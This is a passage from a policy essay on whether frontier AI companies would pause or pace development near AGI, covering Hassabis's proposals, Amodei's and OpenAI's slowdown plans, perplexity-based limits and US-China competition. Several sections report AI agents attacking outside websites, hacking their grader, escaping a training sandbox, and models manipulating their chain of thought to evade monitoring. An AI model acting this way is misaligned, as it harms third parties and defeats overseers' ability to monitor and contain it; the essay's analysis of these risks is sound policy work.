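In October 2023 Hassabis proposed in *The Guardian* that governments start with something like the UN's panel of climate scientists. Later they would add a "Cern for AI safety", and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to audit AI systems. On DeepMind's podcast in August 2024, he still thought a CERN for AI was the best path for the last few years before AGI. In April 2025 he called for both the research center and the inspectorate, according to DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025).

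European governments founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory, in 1954 to pool their money and scientists. An AI version of CERN would do the most dangerous research in one place, and an AI version of the IAEA would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. The research center would be of little use without the monitoring agency, because a developer that didn't join could get to AGI first.

The purpose of the center seems to have grown between 2023 and 2024, from safety research to the final years of AGI development. A center for safety research could work alongside competing companies, but one that took over the final years of development would largely replace them. The comparison with CERN is weakest here, because physicists who share a particle collider give up no profits, as nobody sells their discoveries. A company that moved its AGI research into a shared laboratory would give up the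 product its investors are paying for.

### The premise of a single leader

Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), traces the idea to what Mallaby calls a "singleton" scenario, in which one laboratory develops AGI on behalf of humanity. Rosa Del Mar's (2026) summary of an interview with Mallaby adds that the laboratory would make sure AGI is safe before releasing it. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making authority at the top. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis imagined "a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center" who would work only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby likens it to the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico.

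This evidence is second-hand, because Mallaby is describing in his own words what Hassabis believed years earlier. He did have unusually good access, with more than thirty hours of conversation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. If Mallaby is right, Musk's fear of a DeepMind victory had some basis, though someone can plan to build AGI in one laboratory without planning to rule the world with it.

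A lone leader can safely pause only for as long as its lead lasts, so a longer pause requires the agreement of every rival that would catch up before it ends. Suppose a developer reaches the gray zone with rivals 3, 6 and 15 months behind it, and its scientists need a year to study the system. The two nearest rivals will reach the gray zone within that year and can go past it, so the leader needs them to agree to stop too, but it doesn't need the third rival's agreement.

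By this rule, the leaders of late 2026 have very little room to pause. The best Chinese models are so close behind that a six-month pause would require Chinese companies to agree to it. If American companies had the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, they could pause for about that long without China, but they would still have to agree among themselves.

Bringing in outside scientists could lengthen or shorten the leader's lead. If the best researchers leave rival laboratories to join the project, those laboratories slow down. But the researchers also learn how the leader's system works, and if the project breaks up, they take that knowledge back to their old laboratories.

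The lead also has to come at the right time. DeepMind was arguably the world's leading AI laboratory in 2016, when its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, but AGI was then much too far away for a final stage. Around 2019, according to *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated how much AI systems would improve simply by getting bigger, and it fell behind for a while.

Hassabis may still expect some developers to pull ahead. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, he predicted that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would have "a bigger advantage" over the next few years, because researchers had nearly exhausted the last set of ideas. That prediction reflects well on DeepMind, which is proud of its record in basic research. If he is right, a leading developer might again have time to wait for others, but would also have more to lose by waiting.

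### If several companies get there together

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made a single leader much less likely. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced it, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

Since then, Hassabis has mostly said that the developers would have to agree, and that he doubts they will. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told Axios that rules for AI have "to be international", because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". He compared the problem to climate change and said the lack of cooperation there "doesn't bode well". Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement. Geo News' *International agreement on AI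 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* reported that he made the same point at the SXSW festival in London, citing the many countries that do AI research or host data centers.

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. He said he thought so, and brought up his idea of a CERN for AI. But he added that even a pause by the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He said international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment" and that this would have to change before "the final steps to AGI". New Savanna (2026), a blog, reproduces this from a newsletter by the writer Robert Wright, who called support for a pause on those terms "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other players to agree soon.

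Wright has a point, because a promise to pause if everyone does requires nothing of Google until others have got everyone to agree. The promise still has some value. Each developer may be racing only because it believes the others would refuse to stop, and public statements like this one weaken that belief.

Hassabis has also noted that AI might slow down without anyone agreeing to it. In January 2026, shortages of memory chips and a retreat from open publication were limiting the industry's growth. "It may be a good thing that it's not as fast," he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. A slowdown caused by a shortage doesn't require anyone to have a lead either, but it lasts only until suppliers catch up, and nobody can time it to happen as AGI approaches.

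### A referee for the frontier

Hassabis gave his most detailed answer in July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", that companies and countries were in an "extremely intense, multilayered" race, and that progress at the frontier was outpacing scientists' understanding of it. He proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

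The body would work as follows:

- It would set benchmarks and update them regularly. Any developer whose model passed the thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab", whatever country it came from and whether or not its models were open.
- At first, these developers would voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
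- Once the tests had proved themselves, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.
- If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

The last power is the closest the plan comes to a joint final stage. It doesn't depend on one company being ahead, and government supervision might ease the antitrust problem that competitors face when they agree to hold back. But it falls far short of a CERN for AI. The companies would still compete and keep their own research secret, and Hassabis hoped that other countries would adopt the American framework later. Semafor said the proposal could include "a mandated pause", but Hassabis wrote only of a slowdown.

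He left out most of the details a slowdown would need to work, including who would order it, how long it could last, and what would happen to a company that refused. The body's main power would be over access to the American market, so it could control when a company sells a model but not whether it trains one. A company could keep its newest model off the market and still use it for research.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why rivals such as China would heed an American standards body. Chinese companies that want American customers might submit their models for testing. But the threat of losing those customers would do little to slow a company that sells mainly in China, or a project run by the Chinese government. A slowdown that covered only the West would be "no use" by the argument Hassabis made in Davos.

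A pause just before AGI also has no agreed starting point if some of the people who would have to pause think AGI is already here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said the world was now in the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that AGI had arrived. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and is its chief AGI scientist, disagreed. He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition and gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the *Financial Times*.

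Legg's view of what should happen is close to Hassabis's, but Legg has been less specific. He told the *Financial Times* that capabilities must not outrun safety, and said Amodei's September call to slow down model releases was "worth considering" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Hassabis said of the same call that the "direction is correct".

Two of their colleagues at DeepMind, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, are less inclined to stop. In an essay that month, they worried that competition gives companies less reason to keep their models' reasoning readable by humans, and thought regulation could help. But they wrote that the industry could keep building more capable models if it designed this transparency in from the start.

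### The conditions of the 2014 sale

DeepMind's founders tried to limit what Google could do with AGI when they sold it the company in 2014. They obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for weapons, and another that an independent committee would oversee the deployment of AGI. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Mallaby, calls safety "a formal condition" of the sale. In 2019 *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported that an agreement signed before the sale gave an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Outsiders know these terms only from reporting and from people close to the deal.

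If the terms were that strong, they covered who would control AGI once a company had it, a question OpenAI's founders could not settle in 2017. But the terms bound only Google and gave nobody any say over a rival.

In 2015 DeepMind held a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX and invited Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Both soon backed OpenAI. According to Mallaby, Hassabis believed that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them "to double-cross him". This is Hassabis's side of the story, and Musk had his own reasons to distrust Google. Still, the meeting shows that outsiders who are invited to see a leading lab's plans can decide to compete with it.

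DeepMind's founders next spent years asking Google for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google refused, and Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. That board could still stop a harmful product, but it could hardly act as an independent check on Google.

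DeepMind's other experiments in governance also failed. In 2016 it set up a panel of outside experts to scrutinize its work in health care, but the panel ended after Google took over that work. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists the panel among failed attempts to govern AI, along with OpenAI's nonprofit board and Hassabis's dream of an institution like CERN. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI laboratory in California, to compete with OpenAI.

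### The end of the weapons pledge

Google published AI principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list, which had included a rule against building weapons. Google now decides case by case whether to do such work. It promised to go ahead where the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks, and to use human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

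Hassabis explained the change in a blog post he wrote with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

Amodei and Altman had drawn the same contrast in 2024, in far more detail. Hassabis and Manyika didn't say how large a lead democracies should have, which countries counted as democracies, or what the leading countries should do to everyone else. They also didn't propose using a lead to stop other countries from building AI.

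The post is hard to reconcile with the promise DeepMind's founders obtained in 2014, and TBPN Digest reports that Mallaby accepts that Hassabis has "slipped on the military commitment". Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's rise as a serious competitor in AI might justify a new policy, but the old promise still didn't hold once circumstances made it hard to keep. A promise to slow down before AGI would be much harder to keep, because Google would have to give up the lead when it had the most to lose by doing so.

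Days after the post appeared, Hassabis argued in Paris that AI rules had to be international. Democracies could in principle lead first and then negotiate with China, as Anthropic recommends, and Hassabis's plan for an American standards body that other countries later join follows a similar order. But a laboratory modelled on CERN would have to share its most advanced work with its members. Democracies would lose much of their lead in AGI if China were a member, and China would have strong reason to continue on its own if it were excluded.

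### Can Google compete and still ask everyone to stop?

Google has competed hard while Hassabis has called for cooperation. Mallaby credits him with bringing DeepMind's "strike team" method to the merged laboratory, in which managers suspend open-ended research and put everyone to work on one shared codebase with a definite goal. Within two and a half years, Google's Gemini models were ahead of OpenAI's on benchmarks. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," Hassabis said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026).

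Some of this haste reduced openness about safety. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fortune reported. Publishing a report on time is far easier than pausing and requires no agreement with China.

The best argument for Google is that holding back alone has already failed once. Google had working chatbots in 2022 but didn't release them, for fear that their false statements would damage its reputation as a reliable source of information. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, and Google lost the advantage of being first. Its caution delayed the public release of chatbots by a few months at most. If Google now stopped work on Gemini, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably continue, and Google DeepMind, whose co-founder most wants a joint final stage, would have less influence over whether there is one. Google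 was protecting its brand in 2022, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would act if it thought a model could cause a catastrophe. But it does support Hassabis's claim that the other companies won't hold back just because one does.

Critics can answer that the race was less inevitable than this suggests. The reviewer on LessWrong points out that countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons despite being more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now, and thinks Musk and Altman set off the AI race for reasons unrelated to China. In an interview with Mounk, Mallaby described how DeepMind's founders met at a lecture on AI safety, and how Musk and Altman then planned OpenAI to be safer than DeepMind. He called it "a competitive safety thing", and each new laboratory made a joint project harder to arrange.

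In 2022 Hassabis thought AGI was one or two decades away and wanted a pause in the gray zone before it. By May 2026 he said it could arrive in four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), and in July he wrote that the field was not giving itself "the time and space" to get the next step right. That nearly describes the gray zone, yet Google kept developing Gemini 4. Hassabis can reply that he only wanted a pause that others joined. But Google has not published the terms on which it would stop, such as which companies would have to stop with it and how they would check on one another. Google would lose little by publishing those terms, and rivals could then accept or refuse his offer much more easily.

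According to TBPN Digest, Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward.

He also has less power to act on his views than before. On August 5, 2026, he gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory and answers to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Google's next flagship model was months late at the time, and Pichai assured the staff that the company had the talent, compute and distribution to compete. Jeff Dean, Google's previous chief scientist, left the same day to start a public benefit corporation. He said that working outside a public company left room for decisions that weren't purely in a company's financial interest.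 A pause just before AGI would be such a decision, and at Google it would now be up to Pichai and Alphabet's board.

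## Would the companies slow down or give up a lead?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training on some of their models, and leaders of both companies called for slower AI development. The pauses followed accidents, and both companies have since resumed training. Like Hassabis, they want any longer slowdown to include their rivals.

### How a company spends its lead

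A company uses its lead for safety when it tests, aligns or secures its existing models instead of getting further ahead. If it works at half speed for a year while a rival works at full speed, it loses six months of its lead. If both slow down equally, neither gains on the other, so companies prefer a joint slowdown.

A company can give up some revenue or secrecy and still keep most of its lead. If it delays selling a finished model, it loses revenue, but its researchers can still use the model. If it lets in outside inspectors, it gives up some privacy and staff time. Stopping a training run shrinks its lead more, because its best model stays the same while its rivals' models improve.

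### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his call for a slowdown. One is that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought that this process, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

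His other reason was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere.

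Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the alignment risks of those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

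His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outsiders, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
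- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training, and that progress would still seem fast. He also claimed that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If he is right, Anthropic would not have to give up any of its lead, because American companies would slow down together and China would remain behind them.

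### OpenAI's chief scientist asks for slowdowns

OpenAI published a similar warning six days before Amodei's. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

He was most worried about monitoring. OpenAI relies mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. This is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are getting better at manipulating their chain of thought, and can solve more problems without writing any reasoning down.

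Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to eventually enforce such standards as a condition for further development.

The promise to withhold scaling is stronger than a promise to pause if everyone else does, but it applies only "as needed", and OpenAI decides when that is. Pachocki also thought the best argument for quickly training smarter models was that people will need them to defend against other AI. He added that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Two days later, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's estimate that its AI agents did three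 days of work for every day of work its human researchers did.

Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) objected that when someone argues both that he must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first will ever happen. This is too strong, since OpenAI did pause some of its training later that month. But OpenAI can race on its own, whereas slowing the whole industry would require broad agreement.

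Amodei's proposal drew friendly replies from four people at competing companies, but none of the replies committed a company to slow down. Altman and Musk both responded favorably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. At Google DeepMind, Hassabis thought the direction was right and Legg thought the idea was worth considering. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the responses a rare moment of agreement between competing labs.

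### What have the companies actually stopped?

Both companies stopped training new models over the summer, after disclosing in July that their internal models had hacked outside websites. They largely resumed training after strengthening their safeguards, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington.

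OpenAI paused again in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain it. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure for that cost in the passages the press quoted.

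| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The release of its Mythos model | Four months, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic | Training of new models, after the July disclosures | No length reported; largely resumed by September |
| OpenAI | Training of new models, after the July disclosures | No length reported; largely resumed by September |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models, after the September escape | No length reported |

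The pauses in training are better evidence than the Mythos delay that the companies will risk a technical lead. But each company paused after finding a specific fault in its own systems, and each had its reputation to protect. Stopping because of a general worry is harder, since nothing has gone wrong yet and there is no repair to show when to start again.

OpenAI's September pause doesn't seem to have set it back much. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 and had a stronger model in-house. These accounts don't mention any pause by Google DeepMind.

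The US government forced another interruption, which made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). These were probably Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, since the Center for American Progress reports that export controls took both off the market for weeks. Anthropic deserves no credit for restraint here, but the episode shows that a government can stop a release quickly.

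### An accord without a speed limit

Some of the companies' own employees had also pressed for a joint slowdown. More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies had signed an open letter that asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, though it left open how pacing would work.

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting, and that the White House was considering making the framework binding. The accord so far creates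 no legal duties, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

Amodei later wrote that the accord encouraged steps like his embedded evaluators. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the reported commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models, so a company could keep them all without slowing down.

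The companies have also looked for ways to set limits. Altman went over three proposals that the industry had discussed with OpenAI's employees, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The newsletter expected OpenAI to find that pacing AI is hard and that getting every frontier developer to agree on a method is even harder.

In November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

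The speed limit matters most for anyone worried about a decisive lead because it would slow the process most likely to produce one. Anthropic told investors that same month that it had met its own threshold for automating AI research, so the limit could affect the company very soon.

Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposed letting companies avoid lawsuits by citing their compliance, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. OpenAI had asked for nearly the opposite in 2025, when it sought protection from state AI laws. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and it described its other measures as first steps that it hoped to formalize.

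### A limit measured in perplexity

Limiting AI progress requires a way to measure it, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed one on November 22. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss.

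For example, a model that gave the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, OpenAI measures the model's perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, or a perplexity of 2.7. Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

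Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on this score, and not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI made a small sacrifice by publishing its own scores, since they gave competitors a clearer idea of its progress.

Altman and Brockman built on the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wanted shared rules so that careful developers would not fall behind. According to Constantin, the post did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or the penalty for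 breaking the rules.

A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute, because a developer with better algorithms can build a more capable model with the same chips. In another post by Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure to build limits around.

OpenAI's own figures also show the main weakness of an agreement to limit perplexity. Its pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more useful. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, they could have made most of the same progress without breaking the agreement.

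Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for successful results. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, that have the same loss of about 0.904. GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5, and the difference came from training after pretraining.

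Kaplan thinks the push towards reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path", and Pachocki's September essay supports him. Pachocki warned that a model trained hard enough on very difficult goals can learn to bend aligned-seeming thoughts to achieve them. But he also said that better pretraining lets models do more thinking that nobody can read, so limiting only one kind of training would leave the danger from the other.

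Perplexity scores are also hard to compare, because each company tests its models on its own code and may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, though it has predicted the word no better. An agreed perplexity limit could therefore restrict two rivals quite differently.

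A company could set its own pace by comparing its new models with its old ones, but it would need outsiders to check its rivals' scores before it could trust them. The Rupture Brief found that OpenAI's two November essays included no such check, while Kaplan's post suggested using embedded evaluators.

### Which steps depend on other people?

The companies can take the least costly steps alone. The larger slowdowns need rivals, Congress or China.

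| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Admit embedded evaluators | One company | Anthropic has begun |
| Withhold further scaling when monitoring is too weak | One company | OpenAI has promised this "as needed" and paused in September |
| Stay within common perplexity limits | Each developer, probably only if rivals do the same | No first limit |
| Limit the speed of progress across democracies | Rival companies and their governments | No agreed limit |
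| Set a legal speed limit on self-improvement | Congress | An outline from Amodei |
| Pace development worldwide | At least the United States and China | Steps towards an incident hotline |

Even the first step's effect depends partly on government. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. METR's staff can report a broken promise, but they cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Their reporting is still useful, because companies are more likely to slow down if someone independent confirms that their rivals have. Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, which would answer part of Karpf's objection.

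Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact not to build better models for a year looks very much like such an agreement. A good motive may not protect the companies. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In July Anthropic had called for a mechanism that was "lawful, verifiable, effective", but no proposal so far clearly meets all three conditions.

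In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and want a different structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that meet to agree on how fast to develop AI could also agree on prices, or on standards that no newcomer can afford to meet. But if the companies couldn't coordinate at all, each would have to race or fall behind.

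The companies might get around the problem in two ways. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each developer would adopt the limits individually. Courts treat parallel decisions more leniently than agreements, though a public invitation to match a limit might still attract attention. A law like the one Amodei proposed in November would avoid the problem more cleanly, because the companies would be obeying Congress instead of making a deal with one another.

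None of the proposals brings back OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a careful leader and help it instead. The companies now want to slow down together, so that each keeps its position relative to the others.

### Does pacing need China to stay behind?

Amodei's claim that the United States can pace AI development without losing its lead depends on what China does. If American companies worked at half speed for two years, they would make a year's worth of normal progress and have an extra year to make it safe. The table uses invented numbers and gives leads in months of progress at the normal American pace.

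| China's speed, compared with the normal American pace | US lead after two years, starting from 6 months | US lead after two years, starting from 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6 months behind | 6 months |
| Three-quarters speed | Level | 12 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 18 months |

With a six-month lead, the United States can slow down this much for two years only if China slows too, either by agreement or because it lacks chips. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants from export controls would leave much more room to slow down. In Amodei's favor, Chinese developers who copy American models would have less to copy if American progress slowed, so they might slow down even without an agreement.

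Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause four days before Amodei's essay appeared. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress. After the essay came out, Trump posted that whoever wins AI, wins. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump. Leavy thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model are hard to combine with models that anyone can download and change. Leavy says China is already ahead in open models and notes that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

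Huxiu's commentary made the opposite objection, that if everyone slows down, the country that is behind never catches up, and that international standards and audits would turn the leaders' position into law. It advised China to keep its own pace and to treat safety as an ability to develop instead of a brake. Leavy's fear that China would gain applies if only American companies slow down, while Huxiu's fear that China would stay behind applies if China slows down equally.

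This makes Amodei's third step difficult. He wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In effect, China would agree to slow down while the United States kept trying to stop it from catching up. A post from China's state broadcaster CCTV suggested that Beijing would want to separate real security threats from "merely technological competition", and would want any rules to bind American companies too. Beijing would count export controls as competition. The evaluators inside Anthropic would be easier to present as proof that the rules apply to Americans.

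China may have its own reason to agree. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrollable model from a rushed American lab more than one from its own companies, and that AI chaos could threaten its rule. Both governments could want to prevent that, even though they distrust each other. The think tank suggested starting with a hotline and a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat". In November, Amodei praised the White House for steps towards an incident hotline, which could warn each side of an accident but would not slow either down.

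Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how an advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI is powerful enough to outweigh all of those, there is little reason to assume the United States would still control it. His argument weakens the case for keeping a lead whatever the risks, but doesn't show that a government would be wise to give one up.

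### Is the plan self-serving, or too weak?

Karpf doubts that Amodei is the right person to set the pace, because Anthropic was leading the race when he proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but says he was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

A slowdown that preserves everyone's position favors whoever is first, but Altman and Musk also responded well to the proposal, and neither gains from keeping Anthropic ahead. They may share Amodei's fears, or all the established companies may expect to benefit if rules make it harder for newcomers to enter. The companies' good faith would be easier to believe if their plan required them to give up some of their advantage over newcomers as well as over one another.

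Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that even Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate". He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a race to the top, and that it draws others into both races. He does support a federal law, and he agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called OpenAI's version a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that rises over time can still force a company to wait, but OpenAI has not yet named a level at which it would have to stop. Pachocki told *MIT Technology Review* in December that "we must establish a stopping point". Until the companies set one, outsiders can't tell whether the next model would cross it.

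## Have the companies rejected seizing control themselves?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written that no small group, including an AI company, should use AI to take power. However, each company wrote its own promises, interprets them and can rewrite them. The promises are also clearer about a company that acts alone than about one that acts with its government.

### What Claude should do if Anthropic asks

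Anthropic's plainest statement is in Claude's constitution, the January 2026 document that sets out the values it wants its models to have. The constitution says that one of the most catastrophic outcomes would be a group of humans, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", using AI to seize power "illegitimately and non-collaboratively".

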